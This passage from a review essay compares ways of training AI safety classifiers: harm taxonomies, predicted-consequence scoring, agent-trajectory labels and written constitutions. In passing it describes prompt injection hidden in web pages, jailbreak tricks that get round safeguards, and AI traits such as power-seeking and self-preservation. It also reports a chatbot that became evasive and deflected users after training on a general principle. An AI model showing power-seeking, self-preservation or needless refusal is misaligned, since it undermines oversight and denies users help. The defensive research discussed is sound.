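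The list leaves out election disinformation because that part of the public standard it follows was not yet settled. A message giving voters the wrong polling date therefore counts as safe unless it resembles something in another category. A harm can also be on the list but rare in the training data. The "sensitive information" category covers leaks of confidential company documents, but da Cruz Filho and colleagues found no public collection of such leaks to train on.

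A classifier can also put an unlisted harm in the wrong category. *ProGuard* (2025) removed half the categories from several taxonomies and tested whether models could tell when unsafe content fitted none of those left. The general-purpose models Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini tended to force the content into one of the remaining categories. The error may not matter if the operator only wants to block the message, just as a car can brake for a hay bale that its software misclassifies as a vehicle. It matters more if the operator sends self-harm messages to a counsellor and fraud to the police.

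Making the list of harms longer helps only up to a point. Khan and Prithula (2026), in *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI*, observe that no agreed list exists and propose one with more than 66 types of harm. They checked it against over 1,500 recorded AI incidents and the harms in 16 works of science fiction. *BELLS-O* (2026), a benchmark for safety classifiers, describes existing lists as either too long, with over 50 categories, or too incomplete, and uses 11 categories instead.

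Tests can also favour classifiers that sort messages into the listed categories over those that predict harm. In the evaluation of *Shieldstral*, the classifier from the first section, each test pair has one message from the target category and one from a neighbouring category. The second message counts as a negative example even if it is just as harmful. A classifier that predicted harm perfectly but ignored its type would do badly on this test.

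### A definition that mentions an effect

Perspective API, a free service that Google and its subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017, scores online comments for toxicity. Its *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment partly by its likely effect, as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and "likely to make someone leave a discussion". The service handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, but it will close after 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* explains that AI has advanced and that demand for a separate tool of this kind has fallen.

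According to Google's launch announcement, *When computers learn to swear*, Perspective scores a comment by its similarity to ones that people called toxic or likely to make someone leave. Its training labels record people's opinions about the comments rather than whether anyone left, so although Perspective resembles a large-scale trial of consequence labels, it did not use measured consequences.

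The annotators' instructions also differed from the public definition, as Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*. The definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, but annotators could label a comment toxic for either reason. A rude comment that was unlikely to drive anyone away could therefore count as toxic, so the label is partly a category label for rudeness.

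Hartmann and colleagues also doubt that toxic comments reliably drive people away. They cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from social media feeds reduced the time people spent there, and a study in which toxic Twitter conversations attracted more replies. This evidence is indirect, because a site can gain activity overall while losing the people its users insult. Recording departures would not settle the question either, because people also leave a discussion when a comment has answered their question.

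Perspective fails the first section's test for a consequence label, which is whether the label can change when circumstances do. The service receives a short text without information about the speaker, the target or the earlier conversation. An insult between friends therefore gets the same score as the same words from a stranger, although only the stranger's insult is likely to make someone leave.

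The service also learned shortcuts. In Jigsaw's early tests, it scored "I am a gay man" as toxic because the sentence named an identity. And it carried over poorly to a related kind of speech. On tweets by members of the US Congress, its scores matched human judgements of incivility with an F1 of at most 0.33. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged messages that are harmful, with recall, the share of harmful messages that the classifier flags:

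F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect F1 is 1, or 100 as a percentage. Jigsaw did not design Perspective for political incivility, so the low score is mainly a reason not to use it that way. We can't tell from any of these results how a classifier trained on real effects would do.

### Adding up predicted effects

Li, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *SAFETYANALYST*, built a classifier that does predict effects. It judges a request by what would happen if a chatbot gave a helpful, specific answer. This supplies the condition that a consequence label needs, like "if the vehicle held its speed and course" in the road examples. For each request, SafetyAnalyst goes through these steps:

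1. It lists the stakeholders, meaning everyone the answer might affect, such as the user, businesses or a group the request mentions.
2. For each stakeholder, it lists actions that might harm or benefit them. The harmful actions come from an existing taxonomy, AIR 2024, while the model describes beneficial ones in its own words.
3. For each action, it lists the possible effects. It chooses from 15 kinds of harm, including death, financial loss and damage to ecosystems, and 15 matching kinds of benefit.
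4. It rates the likelihood of each effect as low (under 30%), medium or high (over 70%).
5. It rates the severity on four levels, from minor to major. A minor harm is temporary and easy to reverse, while a major one is irreversible and catastrophic.
6. It marks the effect as immediate or downstream.

To train it, Li and colleagues had larger models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, carry out these steps for 18,901 requests. They then trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on the results, one to predict harms and the other benefits.

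A separate formula turns the predictions into a harm score:

H = Σ γ · w(action) · w(likelihood) · w(severity) · w(immediacy), over all predicted effects

Each w is a weight. For benefits, w(action) is −1, so they lower the score. The factor γ reduces the influence of benefits and downstream effects. A request counts as unsafe if H is above zero. The formula has 28 adjustable numbers, which the researchers fitted to 500 requests already labelled harmful or benign. Sixteen of these numbers are weights for categories of harmful action, such as "Self-harm", "Privacy" and "Criminal Activities".

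SafetyAnalyst correctly marks the request "Can you explain how phishing scams work?" as safe, but only just, with a total of −0.05 for all predicted effects. The largest predicted harm, to the social standing of people at risk from phishing, adds 0.21 to the total. Two predictions of financial loss add 0.07 each. The three largest benefits, all from people learning to recognise scams, subtract 0.13 each. Together, these six effects account for −0.04 of the total. The ranking of the harms is odd, because most people would expect financial loss to be the main harm from phishing.

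Li and colleagues compared the system with nine specialised moderation systems, some in several sizes, and with GPT-4, which they simply asked for a verdict. The scores are F1 percentages, and the average weights each benchmark by its number of requests.

| Classifier | Average | SORRY-Bench (9,450 requests) | AIR-Bench (5,694) | WildGuardTest, ordinary (960) | WildGuardTest, adversarial (796) | HarmBench (159) | SimpleSafetyTests (100) |
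|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 81.6 | 78.2 | 84.5 | 93.4 | 81.6 | 100 | 100 |
| SafetyAnalyst | 81.2 | 75.4 | 88.9 | 90.9 | 79.6 | 96.1 | 88.8 |
| WildGuard | 71.7 | 58.2 | 87.6 | 91.7 | 85.5 | 99.7 | 99.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 64.6 | 59.1 | 68.8 | 86.7 | 61.6 | 98.4 | 99.5 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 62.9 | 53.9 | 74.9 | 85.6 | 46.1 | 91.8 | 95.8 |
| OpenAI moderation | 41.1 | 42.9 | 46.5 | 16.3 | 6.8 | 47.9 | 63.0 |
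| ShieldGemma 27B | 40.6 | 42.3 | 32.0 | 62.4 | 43.0 | 74.8 | 85.7 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 37.3 | 39.0 | 28.6 | 61.3 | 35.8 | 77.2 | 83.7 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 27.4 | 18.5 | 28.6 | 62.2 | 59.2 | 100 | 99.5 |
| Aegis Guard, defensive | – | – | 83.4 | 82.0 | 74.5 | 93.6 | 100 |
| Aegis Guard, permissive | – | – | 62.5 | 77.9 | 62.9 | 87.6 | 99.0 |
| Llama Guard | – | – | 44.7 | 70.5 | 32.6 | 85.6 | 93.0 |

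SafetyAnalyst's average of 81.2, or 0.81, is well above the 71.7 of WildGuard, the best specialised rival.

### Where the extra points come from

Almost all of that lead comes from one benchmark, SORRY-Bench, which supplies 55% of the requests and therefore 55% of the weight in the average. If we leave it out and average the other five columns in the same way, SafetyAnalyst and WildGuard both score 88.3, and WildGuard is ahead in four of the five.

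Part of the gap on SORRY-Bench comes from WildGuard missing harmful requests in Marathi, Malayalam and Tamil. WildGuard is built on a different base model, so this may have nothing to do with predicting effects. SafetyAnalyst was also the best of the systems at catching requests that use persuasion, such as a false appeal to an expert. That advantage is easier to attribute to predicting effects, because flattering or official language doesn't change what the answer would do.

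False alarms have little effect on these averages. Only one of the benchmarks, WildGuardTest, has both safe and unsafe requests, and it supplies about a tenth of the total. On the others, a classifier that flagged everything would score 100. WildGuard does better than SafetyAnalyst on WildGuardTest, although the same team created both WildGuard and the test.

The gain may also come from the teacher models. GPT-4 scored 81.6 without listing any effects, and SafetyAnalyst learned from models of similar or greater ability. Li and colleagues did not train the same Llama model on the teachers' plain verdicts for the same requests, a comparison that would have shown what the effects add.

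The benchmarks also favour categories. SORRY-Bench draws its requests from a list of 45 classes, and AIR-Bench draws its requests from risk categories in regulations and company policies. SafetyAnalyst takes its harmful actions from the AIR 2024 taxonomy, which belongs to the same project as AIR-Bench. AIR-Bench is also the only benchmark on which SafetyAnalyst beats every other system. These benchmarks don't test whether predicting effects helps with a harm that nobody has listed.

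The strongest evidence for predicting effects comes from an experiment within the system. Li and colleagues randomly shuffled one kind of prediction among the requests before calculating the harm score. A larger drop in F1 meant that the verdicts had depended more on that kind of prediction.

| What the researchers shuffled | WildGuardTest, ordinary | WildGuardTest, adversarial | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
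| Nothing | 90.9 | 79.6 | 88.8 |
| Category of action | 88.6 | 78.8 | 87.4 |
| Effects | 79.3 | 71.6 | 79.2 |
| Likelihood alone | 82.0 | 74.4 | 76.6 |
| Severity alone | 90.7 | 80.0 | 89.1 |
| Immediacy alone | 90.5 | 80.5 | 89.3 |

Shuffling the action categories lowered performance by at most 2.3 points, while shuffling the effects lowered it by between 8 and 12. This suggests that the 16 category weights contribute little to the final sum. The system still uses the categories, though, because the model chooses the harmful actions from a taxonomy and then predicts the effects of each one.

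Severity has almost no effect on H, which is strange for a system that weighs consequences. The fitted formula ignores minor harms and gives all the more serious levels the same weight. It also almost ignores unlikely harms and gives a benefit less than 8% of the weight of a comparable harm. H is therefore close to a weighted count of the harms that the model rates as likely and more than minor. A high likelihood rating may partly reflect how suspicious the request looks overall, which an ordinary classifier could learn from "safe" and "unsafe" labels.

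The formula has no weight for the kind of effect either, so a death and a ruined reputation count equally if their other ratings match. Li and colleagues suggest that a business could give financial loss more weight, but the business would first have to add a weight for the kind of effect to the formula.

People who rated SafetyAnalyst's output found only 54% of its predicted harmful effects plausible, compared with 77% of the stakeholders it listed. A classifier evidently doesn't need to predict effects accurately to give good verdicts, at least on these benchmarks.

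Bad predictions can still cause errors, so listing effects helps only if the model knows, or can work out, what they are. One test request was for a post persuading parents to feed honey to babies under 12 months, which can cause botulism. SafetyAnalyst failed to predict physical harm to the babies.

### Harm that the record already shows

A classifier for requests has to predict what an answer would lead to. When an AI agent sends emails, edits files or moves money, a classifier can instead use the record of what the agent did. *AgentDoG2* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, presents a family of classifiers for such records. They label each record "safe" or "unsafe" and identify the source of any risk. For unsafe records, they also identify what the agent did wrong and what real-world harm followed. The taxonomy has 18 sources of risk, 21 kinds of failure and 11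 kinds of harm.

Annotators may assign a harm only if the record contains evidence of it. If a safeguard blocks an agent's attempt to email private data to a stranger, the agent has failed, but it has not caused privacy harm. An insulting message counts as "psychological harm" only if there is evidence of its effect on someone. A malicious instruction hidden in a web page is a source of risk even if the agent ignores it and does no harm. In the road examples, annotators would record the barrel, the driver's mistake and the dent separately.

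The records behind these labels are largely artificial. The researchers started with real, harmless records, inserted a risk and used models to simulate what happened next. The labels therefore describe harm in a simulated story rather than measured outcomes, and they depend on what the designers assumed, as do the labels for the simulated bags in the previous section.

One feature of the training data matches the second section's advice about tie-breaking cases. The researchers made groups of records that begin the same way and contain the same risk, with one unsafe ending and one or more safe ones. In one safe ending, for example, the agent refuses, and in another it carries on with its legitimate work. A model can't fit these records by calling every record with a malicious instruction unsafe.

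The table compares AgentDoG2 with general-purpose models and other specialised classifiers. The overall figures are averages across three benchmarks. ATBench-Pro is the newest and hardest of these, and its records contain an average of 49 uses of software tools. The last column gives the share of unsafe ATBench-Pro records for which the model named the right kind of harm.

| Model | Overall accuracy | Overall F1 | Accuracy on ATBench-Pro | F1 on ATBench-Pro | Right harm named |
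|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol (general) | 78.5% | 80.1 | 62.7% | 67.8 | 47.0% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash (general) | 75.7% | 70.8 | 76.3% | 66.8 | 47.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (general) | 76.6% | 74.6 | 82.2% | 79.2 | 37.0% |
| GLM-5.3 (general) | 82.6% | 78.3 | 83.4% | 75.1 | 20.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B (for chat) | 58.1% | 21.3 | 59.9% | 0.0 | – |
| Qwen3Guard 8B (for chat) | 50.6% | 3.3 | 59.6% | 0.0 | – |
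| StepGuard 4B (for agents) | 77.4% | 74.9 | 67.3% | 60.1 | 0.6% |
| AgentDoG2 2B | 79.6% | 77.0 | 78.3% | 69.4 | 50.2% |
| AgentDoG2 4B | 80.6% | 76.6 | 80.3% | 69.7 | 47.7% |
| AgentDoG2 9B | 81.6% | 76.4 | 78.4% | 64.2 | 44.5% |

The small AgentDoG2 models do about as well as much larger general models, though GLM-5.3 has the highest overall accuracy and GPT-6.1-Sol the highest overall F1. The 2B model identifies the right harm more often than any other model in the table, but it is wrong about half the time.

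These results don't show whether the harm labels improve the verdicts, because *AgentDoG2* doesn't train the same model without them. Its only experiment of this type concerns the source of the risk. The researchers trained two versions of a related classifier that checks each action before the agent carries it out. One version learned to name the source only for unsafe actions, and the other learned to name it for safe actions too. After the first stage of training, the version that named the source for both was better at recognising safe actions, with an F1 of 96.2 compared with 94.7. After the second stage, the gap had shrunk to half a point, with scores of 96.9 and 96.4.

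So the only label whose value the researchers measured describes where a risk came from, not what it led to. This fits the earlier finding that detailed categories can help a model learn a simpler distinction. A model is also plausibly less likely to raise a false alarm if it can label an email as containing a malicious instruction that the agent ignored.

### Harms left out of training

The equivalent of the mattress test would be to train a classifier on fraud, drugs and violence, then test it on something else. A rougher test is to try the classifier on a different dataset. Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, did this with small classifiers that learned from requests labelled "safe" or "unsafe", many with the telling words marked. In one experiment, the largest version scored 87.5 on test requests from the dataset it trained on, but 79.0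 and 70.0 on two others.

The plain labels therefore partly carried over, without any list of effects. But datasets differ in writing style and labelling rules as well as harms, so unfamiliar harms may explain only part of the fall. *Poly-Guard* (2025) found that performance also varies a lot between risk categories, and suggests that developers have given some too little attention.

One way to handle new categories is to write them into the model's instructions. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a classifier that takes the current taxonomy as input along with each message. The classifier did well on several datasets with harms that were not explicitly in its training data. On a new benchmark from the same project, some existing classifiers had an F1 below 30.

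That project also found that training on written reasoning was critical to the results on unfamiliar datasets. This offers another explanation for SafetyAnalyst's score. Listing stakeholders and effects makes a model write at length before giving a verdict, and writing at length may help regardless of the subject.

General-purpose models often do better than specialised classifiers on unfamiliar harms. In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) asked general models from 2024 and 2025 whether requests were harmful. These models scored higher overall than all five specialised products in the main comparison. Some products recognised known tricks for getting round a chatbot's safeguards but missed plain requests for harmful help, because they relied on the features of familiar tricks to detect harm. Mariaccia and colleagues caution that their findings apply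 only to the products they tested.

Tests on agent records gave similar results with newer models. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, both trained on chats, flagged almost none of the unsafe records in ATBench-Pro. They reached about 60% accuracy by labelling nearly every record safe. General models did much better, as did AgentDoG2, which was trained on similar records. A specialised classifier can therefore match a large general model on harms like those in its training data, but it may fail completely on others.

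General models have probably read about far more kinds of harm, and their consequences, than any list contains. That is consistent with the hope behind consequence labels but doesn't test it, because general models and specialised classifiers differ in size and in almost everything else. General models also miss some harms, and a list of categories can draw attention to those that don't sound dangerous. Mariaccia and colleagues found that general models missed most requests for harmful expert advice, and that Llama Guard 4, a specialised classifier, caught somewhat more.

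None of these tests compares the two training targets on a category of harm missing from the training data. That would require training two copies of one model on the same messages, with fraud left out, one to predict categories of harm and the other to predict effects such as financial loss. The copy that predicts effects might detect fraud better, because theft and extortion also cost people money and would still be in the training data. It could have learned from those examples that taking someone's savings is harmful without having seen a fraudulent investment scheme.

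### What lists are good for

A shared taxonomy makes classifiers' verdicts comparable. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues took their categories from AILuminate, a public standard from the industry group MLCommons, because other people cannot compare or cite verdicts based on an improvised list. If two classifiers use the same definition of "self-harm", a buyer can test both on the same messages.

Auditors also need to be able to check a classifier's decisions. Islam and Surdeanu point out that a reviewer may have to verify that a blocked request broke a company's policy or the law. A reviewer can fairly easily see whether a message asks for instructions to make a drug, but would find it much harder to check a claim that the answer has a 30–70% chance of causing lasting distress to the user's family. An auditor can inspect SafetyAnalyst's arithmetic but would still have to judge the hundreds of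 predictions that go into it.

People are more likely to agree on a consequence label when they can see the consequence. People found barely half of SafetyAnalyst's predicted harms plausible. When reviewers rechecked 1,000 records in ATBench-Pro, they changed the harm label in only 42, the source of risk in 69 and the type of failure in 73. The harm label has fewer options, which makes agreement easier, but the reviewers could also look for the harm in the record instead of imagining it.

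The law often works by category. Hartmann and colleagues note that a 2017 German law required platforms to remove clearly illegal content, so platforms had to decide whether a post was of an illegal kind, not how much damage it would do. The list in *BELLS-O* covers three systemic risks from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For some content, weighing the effects would be inappropriate. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues' classifiers always flag child sexual abuse material at the highest severity, and no predicted benefit can offset it.

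A fixed definition is not enough for a reliable audit, however. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without publishing a record of the changes. When researchers rescored a widely used set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, so the number classified as toxic fell by 49%.

Some categories in a taxonomy are also defined by effects. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues' list includes "harmful advice", and advice is harmful only if following it would hurt someone. Telling a parent to give a child honey is dangerous if the child is six months old but normally harmless if the child is six years old. A classifier has to predict the consequence to apply that category correctly, even though its training label names a category.

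## Can a written principle replace labelled examples?

A developer who wants a car to avoid mattresses could write an instruction, such as "avoid anything that would damage the vehicle", instead of labelling examples. A model already trained on text may be able to apply this instruction the first time a mattress appears on the road, using what it has learned about mattresses from text.

The instruction can go into the model's prompt, the text the model receives along with each case. Alternatively, one model can use the instruction to label thousands of cases, and another model can train on those labels. These are judged labels, since a model judges each case by a standard that people wrote.

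### Descriptions instead of class numbers

An early version of the idea kept the list of categories and changed only how the classifier represented them. An ordinary classifier computes

P(class | x) = softmax(O · f(x))

where f(x) is a list of numbers that summarises the input and O is a table with one row of numbers for each class. Multiplying them gives each class a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The rows start out random, so nothing connects "moth" with "butterfly" before training, and a class without training examples has no usable row.

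Hanjie, Deshpande and Narasimhan (2022), in *Semantic Supervision*, computed the rows from descriptions instead:

P(class | x) = softmax(G · M · f(x))

A language model produces each row of G by processing a description such as "The cat is a small carnivorous mammal". M is a table of learned numbers that makes the two lists the same length. To add mattresses to the classifier, someone writes a sentence about them and appends the resulting row to G, without retraining.

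The researchers ran held-out category tests on four datasets. The scores are percentages of correct answers, except for news articles, where they measure how highly the classifier ranks the correct topics.

| What represents each class | News articles | Discussion posts | Everyday photographs | Animal photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors of the class name (earlier method) | 27.1 | 71.2 | 46.6 | 25.0 |
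| Averaged word vectors of a description (earlier method) | 35.2 | 70.4 | 51.0 | – |
| Class name, through a language model | 44.6 | 74.0 | 58.5 | 27.6 |
| One description, through a language model | 29.8 | 63.8 | 47.7 | 33.6 |
| Several descriptions, through a language model | 48.0 | 72.5 | 61.0 | 40.0 |

Each set of photographs had ten held-out classes, so guessing would score about 10%. An ordinary classifier cannot identify held-out classes. On familiar classes, using the descriptions lowered accuracy only slightly, with 73% on everyday photographs compared with 74% for the ordinary classifier.

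A single description per class did worse than the bare class name on three of the four datasets. Hanjie and colleagues suspect that the model relied on incidental features of the wording, which would be the shortcut problem again, this time in the label. If only one class has the word "retractable" in its description, the model can identify the class from that word alone, as it would from a class number. Varying the wording makes this shortcut less reliable. On the news articles, using ten training descriptions per class instead of one raised the score on unseen classes from 35.6 to 50.5.

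Prior knowledge mattered too. The news score was 48.0 with a language model that had already trained on text and 37.4 with the same kind of model starting from random numbers.

These descriptions identify an object but don't cover what it would do to a car. They make it easier to add categories to a list, but somebody still has to think of adding mattresses before the car encounters one. A general principle would remove that requirement, if a model can apply it.

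### One principle against a list

Constitutional AI, a training method from the AI company Anthropic, uses written principles to produce labels. A language model writes two answers to a question. Another model receives the question, both answers and a principle, and estimates the probability that each answer is better. A reward model then trains on those probabilities, and its scores guide the training of a chatbot.

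Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, asked how specific the principles need to be. They wrote four principles for each of five traits: a stated desire for power, for self-preservation and for self-replication, a taste for risk, and insistence on having an identity. For comparison, they wrote nine versions of a general principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity".

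Their cleanest experiment compared two reward models of 175 billion parameters, trained on the same questions and pairs of answers. Only the principles behind the labels differed. The researchers tested whether each model scored the harmless answer above the risky one on nine sets of about 1,000 questions, covering traits related to the five. The model trained with the specific list did slightly better on average. The general principle worked nearly as well for some traits but poorly for identity, where the model trained with it picked the harmless answer just under 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. "Do what's best for humanity" hardly implies that a chatbot should not insist on an identity.

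The order reversed on harms outside the list, where the general principle did better. The researchers tested this on 500 pairs of answers for which four crowdworkers had agreed on the less harmful one. Most involved ordinary harms such as toxic language or illegal advice. The training questions and answers were identical, so the difference must come from the principles. This makes it one of the few experiments on novel harms that isolate the training target. Another reward model, trained with the general principle on a more varied set of 97,706 questions, beat one trained on people's judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness.

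That is good evidence that a broad written target can generalize better than a narrow one, with two reservations. Several of the nine versions ask whether an answer puts humanity's good above the AI's own interests, which is close to the five traits, so the principle was less general than its slogan suggests. It also worked properly on the traits only in the largest model, and the 52-billion-parameter reward models trained with it still missed most of the traits.

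Kundu and colleagues then trained chatbots from the same half-trained model on the same questions. Crowdworkers found that one trained on the general principle and people's ratings of helpfulness was nearly as harmless as a chatbot trained with principles against specific harms, and it expressed less interest in power, wealth and survival. Another, trained on the general principle alone, became evasive after about 250 training steps and told users to consult human experts instead of answering. So the principle replaced the human labels for harm but not those for helpfulness, and the labelling model still had a few worked examples in its prompt.

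The paper concludes that detailed lists still give finer control over particular harms. Its tests cover only what models write, so they don't show whether a chatbot that says it has no interest in power would also turn down power when acting on its own.

### Who decides what the principle means?

A short principle leaves most of the interpretation to the model. Kundu and colleagues call this a potentially huge problem, because a model's interpretation of "best for humanity" depends on its training text and will vary with language, culture and era. Two models could follow the same principle and act differently, and nobody could predict how from the wording alone.

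*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study of robots, gives some idea of how much the model supplies. The researchers collected situations from edited photographs, hospital injury reports and science fiction. In one, a robot cook is told to leave the kitchen with the stove on. They put a constitution, meaning a list of rules, into the prompt of Gemini 1.5 Pro, asked whether the instruction violated it, and compared the answers with people's views on whether the instruction was undesirable. They tested 339 constitutions this way.

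They also ran the test with a prompt telling the model that its sense of good and bad was reversed, but that it must still follow its constitution strictly. Any accuracy that remains should come mainly from the text of the rules.

| Rules in the prompt | Length in characters | Accuracy | Accuracy with good and bad reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| One rule, "You Decide" | 63 | 76.1% | 29.9% |
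| Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| Nine principles from Anthropic | 559 | 86.4% | 69.8% |
| Rules about what a good person would think, amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% |
| 128 rules generated from science fiction | 17,413 | 83.9% | 79.6% |
| 128 rules generated from images, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% |

In the ordinary test, almost any sensible text scored between 84% and 89%. "Do no harm" scored 86.3%, within two points of a constitution as long as a short book. Three words can't contain much guidance, so the score mostly reflects what Gemini had already learned. When good and bad were reversed, accuracy fell far more with the short texts than with the long ones. Gemini can apply a rule such as "do not exit the fenced area" without judging what is good, so the reversal barely affects it.

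The row without rules is not quite comparable with the others, because there was no constitution to violate and the researchers had to ask instead whether the instruction was undesirable. The reversal is also artificial, since a model that had really acquired bad aims might not follow its rules strictly when prompted to.

Specific rules can carry over to new situations too. Sermanet and colleagues generated their robot rules entirely from images, yet a set of six scored 94.7% on the injury reports, compared with 91.1% for "best for humanity" and 89.7% for no rules. The first two scores differ by at most eleven or so answers, since the test had only 319 instructions. The generated rules are also often broad. One of the longer lists, for example, begins with the safety and well-being of humans and other living beings.

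Sermanet and colleagues argue that models still need rules alongside their own common sense, because models differ in what they know, and small, fast ones for robots may know too little about safety. People can also read a written rule, point to it when something goes wrong and change it. They can't check a labelled training set in this way and, as the bags and barrels example showed, it leaves just as much open to interpretation as a written rule does.

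### Principles that a small model doesn't follow

A principle can match people's views and still fail as a training target. Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested the two separately in *C3AI*.

The study used 185 principles and 1,800 conversations in which people had preferred one of two answers. Llama-3-8B, a fairly small language model, chose between the answers according to each principle. Its choices matched people's 57.8% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Wording a principle positively, such as asking for the most reliable answer instead of the least unreliable one, raised the odds of a match by 27%.

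The researchers then used principles from an Anthropic constitution to train two copies of a similar model on 11,230 conversations. They trained one copy with all 58 principles and the other with 15 that a statistical method had identified as stable and not redundant. Another copy of Llama-3-8B judged whether each trained model followed a given principle better than the original. A win rate of 50% means no difference.

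| Principle | Win rate, 58 principles | Win rate, 15 principles |
|---|---|---|
| Non-aggression | 62.7% | 63.3% |
| Caution with medical advice | 62.0% | 63.3% |
| Friendly response | 25.7% | 23.3% |
| Humanity first | 24.7% | 24.3% |
| Ethical sensitivity | 23.3% | 21.0% |
| Average of all 58 | 45.5% | 45.9% |

On average, training on the constitution made the models slightly worse at following it, according to this judge. They improved on narrow prohibitions and got worse on broad ideals, the opposite of what the match with people's choices would suggest. Kyrychenko and colleagues suggest that models follow clear rules about actions more easily because they can't adapt an abstract principle to its context as people do.

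I think the training data explain part of this more simply. The conversations came from a collection about avoiding harm, and a model that learns from them to refuse more often will look cautious about medicine but not friendly. The judge is also weak, since its choices rarely matched people's. On separate safety tests, both trained models clearly beat the original. The model trained with 15 principles was better than the one trained with 58 at resisting attempts to get round its safeguards, and slightly worse at refusing misuse, so most of the list seems to have been redundant.

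The poor result for "humanity first" fits the earlier finding that a general principle needed a very large model. The result doesn't show that specific principles train better, because both models learned from a mixture of specific and general ones.

### Rules from the safety manual

A US workplace rule reads, "When ascending or descending a ladder, the user shall face the ladder." It prescribes conduct without giving an example or describing a consequence such as a fall. Somebody once judged that climbing with one's back to the rungs leads to falls, and the rule gives the resulting instruction without the reasoning.

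Unlike the label "ladder", a label based on the rule depends on circumstances, because it changes when the worker turns round on the same ladder. But the rule applies only to the things it names, so a worker who climbs a stack of boxes breaks no ladder rule despite being in as much danger. Other rules in the same manuals do require a prediction, such as the ban on carrying a load that could make the climber lose balance and fall.

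This rule is one of 54 in CompliVision, Ng and colleagues' safety-rule dataset from the first section. They took the rules mainly from US workplace regulations and Australian road law and grouped them into 15 sets, five each for traffic, construction and warehouses. For every image, a model has to decide whether the scene complies with, violates or falls outside each of the five relevant sets. This gives 15,030 pairs of an image and a rule set.

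They tested LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, before and after training on such pairs. The table gives its accuracy.

| | Traffic | Construction | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "not applicable" | 58.5% | 66.9% | 55.6% |
| Given the rules, no training | 60.4% | 39.8% | 39.0% |
| Given the rules and asked to explain, no training | 66.0% | 52.0% | 50.6% |
| Trained on 1,500 pairs | 85.6% | 84.8% | 81.8% |
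| Trained on 1,500 pairs, with explanations | 90.4% | 88.6% | 87.0% |
| Trained on about 4,000 pairs | 89.6% | 90.6% | 83.2% |

The first row is the share of "not applicable" labels in the dataset. In construction and warehouses, the untrained model scored below that share, so written rules were no substitute for labelled examples in those two areas. LLaVA-CoT, the best of four models tested without training, reached about 68% across the three areas. All four had only 7 to 11 billion parameters, and a current large model might do far better.

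Training helped a great deal, but the improvement doesn't show that the model learned to apply rules in general. The same 15 rule sets appear in the training and test data, so the trained models were tested on new images but not on new rules. Only the untrained models had to apply the rules without training examples. The equivalent of a held-out category test would be to train a model without the ladder rules, for example, and then test it on ladders.

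The two rows with 1,500 pairs compare training with and without written explanations. For uncertain cases, people wrote feedback explaining the correct answer, such as that a worker in a hard hat was handling chemicals without a face mask. With these explanations, accuracy rose by about four to five percentage points, and in traffic and warehouses it passed the result from 4,000 pairs without them. Some of the gain may come from having the model explain itself, which also helped without training. The explanations also took people extra time to write, so fewer pairs doesn't necessarily mean less work. Still, an explanation identifies the missing mask as the problem, which an answer of "violated" leaves unclear.

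### Rules still need cases

Even the people labelling CompliVision needed a second document of conventions to apply the rules. Under these conventions, every lifted item counts as heavy, firefighters are excused from wearing helmets, stepladders count as ladders, and using anything else as a ladder is a violation. Ng and colleagues had also dropped clauses containing "except" or "unless" to make the rules clearer, so one rule forbids drivers to stop in an emergency stopping lane even in an emergency.

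Models have the same difficulty. When Sermanet and colleagues tried their system on live video, it rejected cutting a banana because a rule protected fragile items. To find such problems in advance, they had a language model imagine a situation in which a rule gives the wrong result, then amend the rule to cover it. They repeated this process several times. Asimov's First Law, for example, would stop a robot surgeon from making an incision, so the amended version requires the robot to minimise harm. Ten rounds of amendment raised the score of one set of 32 rules from 68.7% to 81.3%, averaged over the ordinary and reversed tests, but lowered the score of the Three Laws from 75.1% to 67.7%. An amendment that fixes an imagined case can therefore make a rule worse elsewhere.

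Courts have long dealt with vague rules. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares a model applying a principle to a judge applying a statute. The judge starts with the text and then looks at how earlier courts applied it. If several readings still fit, she chooses between them based on values such as justice, and her decision becomes a precedent for later judges. Caputo cites the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart on why the text can't settle every case. Legislators don't know what situations will arise, and they haven't fully decided what they want.

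This comparison is the most useful reply to the worry about vague principles, because it gives labelled examples a smaller and more definite role. The instruction "avoid anything that would damage the vehicle" already covers the mattress and the steel barrel, but it leaves open whether a scratch counts as damage and whether the car should brake hard for a bag with a one in ten chance of holding rubble. A few labelled examples could settle both questions, like the tie-breaking cases in the second section.

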